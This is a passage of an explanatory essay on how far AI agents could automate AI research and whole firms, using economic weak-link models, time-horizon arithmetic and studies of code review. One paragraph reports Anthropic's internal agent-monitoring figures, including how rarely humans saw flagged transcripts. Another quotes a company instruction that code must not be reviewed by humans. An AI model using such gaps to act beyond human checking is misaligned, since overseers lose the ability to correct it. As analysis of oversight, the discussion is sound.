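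People have already become less important in a few places. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic dropped from 27% to 9%. Companies can stop hiring beginners long before they can do without the researchers who direct the agents.

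One OpenAI pretraining researcher thought he was still better than AI agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

### Why CSET's experts disagreed

Participants at the CSET workshop came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. They agreed that AI companies already used their own models for research and would use them more. They also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI at an increasing pace, was possible enough to prepare for.

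The two groups can interpret the same laboratory differently. An engineer who has Claude do most of her coding may be at the start of a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one sooner. Her change may also resemble the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers much more productive but still left people to decide what to build.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute, because each view depends on different assumptions about how AI research works. METR's result, for example, is compatible with both views. People who expect a feedback loop can treat a doubling of Anthropic's pace as its beginning, while those who expect progress to level off can accept the same doubling and reply that AI has taken over the easy part, so the rest will take longer. OpenAI's September report gives the second view some support, predicting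 that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against an early plateau, because METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, but he takes the report as evidence that full automation may be close. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1964, had in mind a machine that could already surpass people, so a faster laboratory still staffed by people is at most an early stage of what he described.

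AI can speed up a laboratory's research without replacing its researchers. Cotra, who now works at METR, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns speed, so crossing it does not imply crossing her supremacy threshold, which concerns what happens when people leave. If a laboratory worked three times as fast as before but people still supplied every important idea, Y would have tripled and Y(A) could still be close to zero. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

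Anthropic has described three scenarios for AI, The Decoder reports. In the first, which the company considers unlikely, progress levels off. In the second, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. Only the third, in which AI fully develops its own successors, would require AI research to proceed without people. The second could look almost as dramatic from outside, because a company whose staff accomplish a hundred times as much would change its industry even if it still needed those 100 people.

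### Measurements that could narrow the dispute

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. They note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not tasks such as choosing between research ideas. A company could begin with records it already has, such as how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and how it divides computing between uses. It could also publish which actions its agents may take without permission and how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions.

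Another of their metrics is capital's share of research spending, which would rise as a laboratory bought more computing relative to human labour. As with the $1,000 test, though, a small share for people wouldn't show that the laboratory could do without them. The time its researchers spend correcting agents is probably more revealing. If that time falls while the agents' results stay equally good, the agents depend less on the researchers. But it would also fall if the researchers just stopped checking, so the laboratory also has to measure the quality of the results.

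Chan and colleagues suggest going back over earlier work to see which AI errors escaped review. Anthropic's monitoring figures show why this would help. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and people saw about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This could be an efficient use of their attention or far too little checking, depending on what the rest contained. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would help to find out.

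Companies may refuse to publish some of this for the reasons McCandlish gave. Toner and colleagues want better access, since outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. But those totals would hide important differences between laboratories, such as whether a laboratory lets agents choose experiments or still assigns them every task.

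A randomised comparison between people and AI is the metric that comes closest to the removal test. Chan and colleagues warn that it takes much more effort than surveys or benchmarks. A laboratory could randomly divide 60 small research projects among researchers without agents, agents without researchers, and researchers using agents. Each project would get the same budget, including wages, and senior researchers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The laboratory would then have estimates of Y(H), Y(A) and Y for projects of that size.

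It would be harder to test what agents do between projects, when someone has to decide which result deserves the next large training run. The experiment would need to run for several rounds, with agents in one group choosing their own next project. It would also have to be repeated with each new generation of models, because a year-long study could end after the laboratory had stopped using the agents it tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

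## How uneven abilities change the timing

OpenAI's agents succeed much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code that runs finished models for users. A laboratory needs both kinds of work, so neither success rate nor the average of the two shows when agents could run it without people. How long the weakest ability delays that date depends on whether a weak step only slows the work down, spoils the result, or can be worked around by the organisation.

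### A slow step and an unreliable step

Suppose a pump manual takes 100 days, with each step following the last. AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 days stay as they are. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Even infinitely fast AI would make the process only 10 times as fast as it was without AI, because people would still do a tenth of the work. Giving AI half of that tenth would help far more, making the process almost 17 times as fast. If AI did all the work at its usual speed, the manual would take one day. Automating the last tenth therefore multiplies the firm's speed by about 11, slightly more than automating the first nine-tenths did.

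An AI-only firm has to use AI for the last tenth of the work even if AI is bad at it. If AI needs 20 days for that tenth and people need 10, the AI-only firm finishes its manual in 20.9 days and the human-AI firm in 10.9. The AI-only firm catches up when its AI is as fast as people at that work, and further improvements in the other nine-tenths hardly affect when this happens.

Unreliable steps can do more damage than slow ones. Suppose producing a manual takes ten steps that must all succeed, and failures at different steps are independent. AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 50% of the time at the last. The chance that the whole manual is right is 0.99⁹ × 0.50, or 46%. If a person who succeeds 95% of the time does the last step instead, the chance rises to 87%.

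If AI became perfect at the nine steps it already does well, the AI-only firm's success rate would rise from 46% to 50%. Raising its success at the weak step from 50% to 55% would help just as much. To match the human-AI firm without improving at the other nine, AI would have to reach 95% at the weak step, or somewhat less if the person is expensive or slow.

### Weak links in economic models

Economists call this kind of process O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which workers can make a mistake at any of several tasks. In the model, firms put highly skilled workers together because a reliable worker adds more when the others are reliable too, and wages rise steeply with skill. In the ten-step manual, for example, replacing a 90% reliable person with a 95%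 reliable one at the last step raises the overall success rate by 4.6 percentage points if the other nine steps are each 99% reliable, but by only 1.9 points if they are each 90% reliable. Better AI at nine steps therefore makes a good person at the tenth more valuable.

The person may also get better at the tenth step once AI has taken over the others. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities are multiplied together to determine output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on each of the others.

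Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the product's value is the two qualities multiplied together. The product is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that did one task with a quality of only 0.3 would raise the value to 0.3, because the worker could spend the whole day on the other task and do it perfectly. Using a machine for the second task too would then lower the value unless it did that task perfectly. Leaving wages aside, AI could take over the first task while it was still much worse than the worker, but it would have to be far better than that to take over the second. A firm that saw AI take over most of a job early could easily expect it to take over the rest sooner than it would.

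Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* connects this to a suggestion that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the manual firm, ten employees might share the last tenth of the work. If it divides evenly, it takes one day instead of 10, and the whole manual takes 1.9 days instead of 10.9. An AI-only rival would then have to do that last tenth in one day to match that. But some work, such as a negotiation with one customer, doesn't get ten times faster with ten people. Gans also points out that a firm may need fewer people if demand for its work doesn't grow.

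Most real processes are less strict than the ten-step chain. For example, very good drawings can partly make up for dull text. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that σ is below 1. This means that every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits total output even if output from all the others is unlimited.

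The table applies a simple version of their equation to ten equally important tasks. Output starts at 1, AI multiplies the output of nine tasks by 100, and people either keep doing the tenth as before or stop.

| Elasticity σ | Output if people do the tenth task | Output if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 63 | 0 |
| 2 | 83 | 81 |

With σ = 0.5, the result is the same as under Amdahl's law. With σ = 2, an AI-only firm that couldn't do the tenth task at all would still produce almost as much as one that kept its people. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about how much output depends on the tasks AI does badly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the difference between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to weak links.

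Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much weak links have mattered. If US private businesses had kept improving their machines since 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. In the simulation that continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

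These numbers are preliminary, and they depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. Their model also covers whole industries and economies, where work such as farming and plumbing has to be done. A single AI-only firm can choose a business with fewer weak links, so it could succeed decades before an economy without human workers did.

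### When keeping a person is cheapest

A person can remain worthwhile even if AI could learn to do the whole task, because the last improvements in accuracy may cost too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI. The cost of the task is

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

where W is what the task would cost in wages without AI, δ is the share of the task that suits AI, r is the share of that part's labour that the AI saves, and κ is the cost of the AI. Both r and κ rise with accuracy. Extra accuracy is worth buying as long as it saves more in wages than it adds to κ. If the additional cost exceeds the additional saving before the AI reaches the accuracy the task requires, the cheapest choice is to stop there and let a person do the rest.

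Suppose AI could do everything in a task that costs $100,000 a year in wages, so δ = 1. An AI system costing $20,000 saves 80% of the labour, and one costing $50,000 saves all of it. The cheaper system plus a part-time employee costs the firm $40,000, which is $10,000 less than full automation, because automating the last fifth of the work would save $20,000 in wages but add $30,000 in AI costs.

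Li and colleagues estimate r by measuring how much uncertainty the AI leaves for a person to resolve. If a scan could show any of 16 equally likely conditions, a doctor needs the equivalent of four yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. An AI that narrows the list to two leaves one question, so they would count it as saving 75% of the labour. That probably overstates the saving when the doctor has to examine the whole scan again before trusting the shortlist.

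Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, using data on 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with those tasks. For firms that build their own systems, they estimate that automating about 11% of the tasks' labour cost would be cost-effective, mostly through partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation.

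The study's results on scale make that conclusion less convincing for organisations that use general models. If ten firms share the AI costs in the example, each pays $22,000 for the cheaper system and the part-time employee, but $5,000 for full automation. AI companies already spread the cost of training a model over a huge number of customers. The study also estimates that when a whole industry shares a system, firms that adopt it usually automate the large majority of the task.

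The cost of accuracy can also fall. If the extra $30,000 for full automation halved every year, it would drop below the $20,000 wage saving after about seven months. But Li and colleagues hold wages, output and the set of tasks fixed, and leave out any benefit from AI that is more accurate than people. Their "full automation" also covers only the part of a task that suits AI, so when δ is below 1, people still do the rest. An organisation made up of such tasks would still need people, even if every task met the condition for full automation.

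### Turning a lag into a delay

If AI is improving steadily at everything, a weak ability arrives late by the time it takes to catch up. Suppose an AI system's time horizon is 16 days for writing software and one day for planning a project. If both horizons double every four months, planning reaches two days after four months, four days after eight, eight days after a year, and 16 days after 16 months. In general, an ability whose horizon is R times shorter arrives

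doubling time × log₂ R

later. With R = 16, that is four doublings, or 16 months. A large gap in ability can therefore mean a fairly short delay. With R = 100, it is still only about 27 months.

Planning stays 16 months behind software even though the gap between their horizons grows in days. After four months, software's horizon is 32 days and planning's is two, so the gap has doubled from 15 days to 30. The delay grows only if planning's horizon doubles more slowly than software's. With a doubling time of eight months, planning would take 32 months to reach 16 days. If the organisation needed a horizon of 64 days for both, software would reach it in eight months and planning in 48, a delay of 40 months.

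An organisation usually needs several abilities, and the last one AI acquires determines when AI could outperform it. Suppose each of three essential abilities has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. If their arrival dates were independent, the chance of having all three by then would be 12.5%. The true chance is probably higher, because a better model tends to be better at many things at once, but it can't exceed 50%.

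The formula doesn't apply to every obstacle. Bot checks and rules about who may sign a contract have no time horizon, so nobody can predict their end by counting doublings.

### Working around a weak ability

These calculations assume that the organisation doesn't change how it works until AI can manage the weakest step. AI's strong abilities may let the organisation avoid that wait. In the ten-step manual, AI succeeded at the last step half the time. If it can recognise a good result and try again, five independent attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one success. The whole manual then succeeds 88% of the time, slightly more often than with the 95% reliable person. Five attempts may also cost far less than the person's pay.

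Retrying only works if someone or something can recognise success. If the firm couldn't tell the good version from the bad ones, it would have to pick one at random, and its chance of success on the last step would be back at 50%. Retrying also fails if AI makes the same mistake every time.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how retries can lead a firm to give AI work that people do better. In the paper's model, a firm can have AI carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final result. If the check fails, AI repeats all the steps.

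| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to prompt AI and check one attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do A and B, because doing them by hand takes less of the person's time than using AI. Step B takes 6 units by hand but 3.5/0.30, or about 11.7, with AI, because AI needs more than three attempts on average. Only C should go to AI, at 4/0.90, or about 4.4 units, so the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. But if AI does all three steps and the person checks only C, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 units. AI fails at the chain about three times out of four, but each failure takes only 4 units of the person's time. AI's reliability at A and the quick check at C more than make up for its weakness at B.

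The order of the steps matters as well. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the easier and harder steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. When the two easier steps are next to each other, AI should do both, and the total cost falls from 28 to about 24. The handover can also be sudden. When the easier steps are adjacent, the firm should use no AI until its success rate at each of them reaches about 61%, and then hand over both at once. A manager who had seen no benefit from several better models could wrongly conclude that the next one wouldn't help either.

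Demirer and colleagues also compared their predictions with data on how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps AI carried out tended to be adjacent, and among similar steps, people were more likely to give AI those whose neighbouring steps it was also doing. These patterns fit the model, but they don't prove that firms save checking time in this way. Demirer and colleagues had to use a language model to work out the order of the tasks in many occupations.

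The model shows how people's work could shrink to checking, but it doesn't cover a firm run only by AI, because a person checks the end of every chain. It also assumes that this person never makes a mistake. If AI did the checking and accepted as much bad work as the automated judge for the freelance projects did, work from many of the failed chains would reach customers.

Organisations can also redesign work to avoid needing the weak ability. When the customer's engineers change a seal in week six, the manual firm has to work out which chapters, drawings and translations this affects. AI may be bad at that, but it can translate very cheaply. An AI-only firm could redo all eleven translations after every change instead of working out which pages were out of date, which would be prohibitively expensive with human translators.

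An AI-only firm could also avoid products that need its weakest ability. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents an earlier economic model in which a single weak link does great damage to a production chain, but consumers switch easily between finished products. Under those conditions, the firm might sell spare-parts catalogues instead of repair manuals, for example, and still compete for the same customers' money.

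These workarounds have limits. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent thousands of emails and won no customers. A human-AI rival can also use the same workarounds. It can retry steps that take few resources, retranslate everything and sell the same catalogues, while its people still do whatever the redesign couldn't remove.

### Work that is easy to check

Software is a good test of how far workarounds can go, because an AI system can check much of its own code by running it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looks at programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's usual tasks, and that it could be more than 100 times as long. He had expected it to be about four times as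 long.

In this method, an AI system writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats until the budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm, because a test usually exposes it and the system can try something else. Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models, since they can reward correct solutions automatically.

Greenblatt thinks checking during the work matters more than checking during training. He compares three kinds of task: those AI can check itself, those a developer can check during training but AI can't check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. In his view, AI's performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. An AI-only organisation might therefore benefit more from good ways to check its own work than from training its models on more tasks.

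Greenblatt tried his set-up on two software projects that he estimated would take people between three and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of initial instructions, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One result was close to beating a commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poor in both projects. Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, and the estimates are his own, so others can't check them.

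The agents' main weakness was judgment. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. In his safety research projects, Greenblatt often made up for their poor judgment by having them do the work much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra work of little value. This is some evidence that effort can substitute for judgment, at least on fairly straightforward projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks.

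But Greenblatt expects the agents to do much better if a person spends 15 minutes advising them every so often, perhaps once a day, because they make mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely knows the project. If he is right, a human-AI team would beat agents working alone even on work that suits AI unusually well, and it would take very little of the person's time.

A commenter on the post questioned whether Greenblatt's projects were best described as having a horizon of months or years. He proposed imagining an unlimited supply of people who each work on a project briefly and know little about the rest of it, and asking how long each would need for the group to succeed. If the task is to reproduce an existing program and there is a full set of tests, for instance, one person can fix a failing test and leave the next to someone else. He suggested that, by this measure, the projects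 might need a horizon of only a few days or a week. Such a group would also write messy code and make many mistakes that the tests don't cover, much as AI does.

Greenblatt replied that this was plausible, but AI might become especially good at working in small pieces because it can take in written notes very quickly. He added that a week-long horizon, measured this way, could already speed up AI research a lot.

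At one doubling every four months, the lag formula converts a factor of 20 into about 17 months. If much of that factor comes from how easily the tasks divide, however, waiting 17 months may not be enough for other work. The organisation would also have to find a way to divide that work, or AI would have to understand much larger pieces at once. Organisations already divide most of their work among people who know little about the whole, so some of it may be easier to hand over to AI than its length suggests, but that does not include deciding what the pieces should be.

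Most programming isn't entirely easy to check either. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large software projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use as it was, because it had too few tests, the wrong formatting or poor overall quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that people who maintain such software would not have accepted many of the solutions that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. METR doesn't interpret this as a fundamental limit on the agents, which might have done better with more feedback or better prompting.

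Some of these faults can become easy to check. A program can detect formatting errors and measure how much of the code the tests cover, so agents could fix the formatting and add missing tests before submitting their work. It is much harder to write a test for whether another programmer will understand the code in two years.

The need for reliability causes a separate delay. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years or decades on the easy-to-check tasks, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. If the 50% horizon is one working year and the 90% horizon is one day, the gap is about eight doublings, or 32 months at the same pace. A firm that can discard half its attempts could then use AI for year-long projects almost three years before one that needs nine out of ten to succeed.

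### Whether the gaps are closing

Greenblatt's observations suggest that some gaps were growing in early 2026. He thinks progress on the easy-to-check tasks was faster than exponential, because making a task longer adds less risk of failure when a system can keep noticing and correcting its own mistakes. He also thinks judgment was improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks. One explanation he considers is that judgment depends mainly on pretraining, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower, though larger training runs planned for 2026 might speed it up. These are one experienced user's impressions, and he had no measurements of judgment.

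According to Greenblatt, AI's horizon was also two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, but this gap didn't seem to be growing quickly. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap amounts to a delay of four to six months. AI's performance on ordinary work inside these companies may therefore not lag far behind its benchmark results, although a random sample of tasks could easily miss the few decisions that matter most.

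OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap between short and long tasks is narrowing. In March, its agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own 57% as often as two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, the figure was 76%. But both kinds of task take less than a day, and changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Agents also improved on freelance projects, which are harder to check, though they still failed most of them.

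There is also an economic reason to expect gaps to close. When one weak ability limits what an organisation can do, improving it becomes more valuable than improving anything else. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines become more productive at a task as they get more data about it. If tasks are complements, investment moves towards those with little data, and automation eventually becomes complete. This holds for any relationship between data and productivity, as long as more data can raise productivity without limit. That condition may fail for judgment about rare decisions, since a firm that chooses a new market once every ten years produces very little data about such choices. The result also doesn't establish how long complete automation would take.

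Most experiments leave out the work on which AI is weakest, so they don't settle the matter. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of the experiments it reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. The paper counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much knowledge of the context it requires.

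An organisation could collect better evidence from its own work. The manual firm could record the date when AI first met its standard for each kind of work, such as torque figures, translations, and deciding what to change when a customer's pump changes. If the intervals between these dates shrank, the firm would have some reason to expect AI to meet its standard for the remaining kinds soon. Its staff would still have to judge the hardest work themselves, because AI would probably learn early to do any work that a program could score.

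## The fully automated firm: what would make organisations remove people

Even if AI met a firm's standard for every kind of work, the owners would still have to decide whether to remove the people. They might remove them before AI could properly replace them, or keep them for years afterwards. Some writers expect AI-only firms to have such large advantages that competition would force owners to remove people.

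The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a detailed case for these advantages in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can, and imagines a company in which all the workers and managers are AI. He thinks the larger advantages are collective and come from AI workers being digital, and that most people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be.

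### A firm made of copies

A firm with one excellent AI engineer can run a million copies of it, all with the original's skills and judgment. Because the copies share the cost of training, the firm can afford to train the original very thoroughly. If teaching an AI translator everything about pumps cost $10 million, a firm with a thousand copies would pay $10,000 per copy. The firm could also copy a manager, or a whole team that works well together. Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

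Merging combines what the copies have learned. A central model could take in this knowledge from written summaries, from the internal numbers that models compute with, or through direct changes to its own weights, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on filtered reports. If one copy in the pump-manual firm found that Polish technicians misread a symbol, every other copy could soon have that information too.

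Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. The central model could send out distilled specialists, for example to run a data centre, and later absorb what they had learned. Scaling means using more computing for the decisions that matter most. Patel thinks it could be worth Google paying $100 billion a year to run its AI chief executive, which could compare 1,000 strategies before Google bought another company.

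The firm could also evolve. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's idea that successful companies fail to take over every market because nobody can copy their people. An AI firm could copy itself into a new market, and profits and losses would determine which copies survived.

A human-AI firm could use most of these methods for its own agents, so they don't favour an AI-only rival. But an AI-only firm would be easier to copy in full. Suppose the manual firm has three people supervising its agents and wants to open 100 branches, each serving a different kind of manufacturer, such as makers of turbines or lifts. An AI-only rival would just need more computing power, while the human-AI firm would have to train another 300 people or spread its three supervisors very thinly. People could therefore limit how fast a firm grows even if they improve the results of every branch they work in.

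Patel calls the essay speculative and is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work. He assumes human-level AI from the start, so the 25% is not his estimate of how likely AI-only firms are to appear by any particular date.

Some of his mechanisms are also doubtful. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but coding agents that run on the same model miscommunicate a lot today. Those agents exchange text, and sharing internal numbers might work better. Running more simulations helps only if the simulations are accurate. A chess program is given the exact rules of the game, but an AI chief executive that misunderstands a competition regulator could make the same mistake in all 1,000 simulations. If 30,000 managers are copies of one model, they also share its blind spots.

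Patel himself expects the gap between what managers and shareholders know to widen. AI employees might no longer pursue interests of their own, but AI managers would know everything while shareholders would know no more than they do now. He also doubts that one firm would necessarily take over the economy. In Ronald Coase's theory, firms exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying every service on the market. AI would make internal coordination cheaper, so firms would probably grow. But a firm that grew too large could misjudge what customers want, because it would rely less on market prices to correct its plans.

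### Managers before manual workers

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) imagines a more gradual route in *A brief history of the automated corporation*. He writes as if looking back from 2041 and says the scenario is not a prediction. Companies first automate single tasks with specialised systems, then in the early to mid-2030s start using AI to decide what else to automate. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks, and their human boards still do much of the managing.

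AI then takes over whole layers of management within a few years. People keep many physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. By 2041 AI essentially runs a clear majority of new companies. Nearly every country still requires a human board of directors, but the directors increasingly leave their work to AI.

A typical company in the middle of this scenario has a human board, AI managers and human manual workers. It is still a human-AI organisation, but people no longer hold the jobs they would have under many plans for overseeing AI. Andon Market, with its AI manager and human shop staff, is already organised roughly this way.

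A commenter on the scenario points out that management consists of many tasks, and that AI may take over scheduling long before strategy. Small companies that can't afford a project manager might accept an AI one that is worse than a professional, because they would otherwise have none. AI can therefore spread through management before it is as good as human managers.

### Price and speed

In Cotton-Barratt's scenario, companies that are slow to automate fail because they can't compete on price. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, asks executives to imagine an insurer with no employees that charges 50% less than its rivals and settles claims in minutes. The institute doesn't know whether such firms are five or 15 years away.

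The 50% price cut looks optimistic. If an insurer pays out $70 in claims for every $100 it collects, removing all its other costs would cut the price by 30% at most. To cut it further, the insurer would have to pay out less, for instance by detecting more fraud. Price is a stronger reason to remove people where wages make up most of the cost, as they probably do in the manual firm.

Suppose that firm has 40 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, or $4 million in total. With three employees and $1 million of AI, it would cost $1.3 million a year to run. Dismissing the last three would bring this down to $1 million. Going from 40 employees to three saves nine times as much as going from three to none. But removing the last three still cuts costs by almost a quarter, which could be decisive when firms compete on price, unless those employees are worth at least $300,000 a year to the firm.

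AI also costs more as firms use more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Each developer produced only about 1.7 times as many code changes, so the tool's cost per change rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. This spending is still small compared with a programmer's pay, though OpenAI's researchers already use agents at far greater expense.

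Speed matters most when customers pay for it or when decisions depend on one another. A firm doesn't always have to remove everyone to be fast. If the imagined insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and its AI refers 5% of them to people, ten employees who handle 50 claims each can keep up, and 95% of customers never wait for a person. But if the insurer grows to 100,000 claims a day, it needs 100 employees for this work, unless the AI refers fewer claims or people spend less time on each.

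### When people can't keep up with checking

The software company that He and colleagues studied faced this choice. Engineers submit each change as a pull request, which other engineers usually review before it is merged into the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer opened 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Some of this increase may have had other causes. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5 times. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so the exact effect is uncertain.

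The company's number of pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment.

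The company therefore removed people from part of its work because they couldn't keep up, although nobody had shown that AI reviewed better. So far, developers haven't had to undo a larger share of changes, and they have been no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. A firm in this position can remove people too early, or keep them too long, without noticing.

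The same pressure appears in a much larger sample. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, while the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to people still having to review, test and release the code.

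The estimated elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, which is low enough for the human stage to limit output. In a simple version of the underlying equation, with two equally important stages, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. If the firm could also double its capacity at the human stage, output would be 2.5 times the original level. Firms therefore have a strong reason to automate reviewing and releasing too.

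The gap between 180% and 30% somewhat exaggerates the problem. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. A release may also contain more new features than it used to. But the gap is large even for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

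A firm that removed human reviewers to release software faster would still have to find users for it. Most of the four app marketplaces in one study had more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

AI review hasn't clearly made reviewers' work easier either. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

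Organisations have set opposite rules on human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, requires human review of every pull request. Both can use much the same models, so the choice depends partly on how much harm a bad change could do and who would be responsible for it.

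### Who answers for an AI-run company

An AI-only organisation can have human owners, so the AI doesn't necessarily need to be a legal person. But someone has to sign contracts, and someone has to pay if the organisation causes harm.

Legal scholars disagree about how far existing law allows AI to run a company. Lynn LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that an algorithm can lawfully have sole control of an American limited liability company (LLC), and of most other kinds of legal entity in most countries. Technical.ly notes that US states don't require a person to oversee an LLC's operations, and that in some states an LLC can exist without an owner, for instance after all the partners have died. Robert Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, reads business law as requiring corporate managers to be natural persons, though he thinks AI managers could create more value. A firm can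 formally meet such a requirement by appointing a director who signs whatever the AI proposes.

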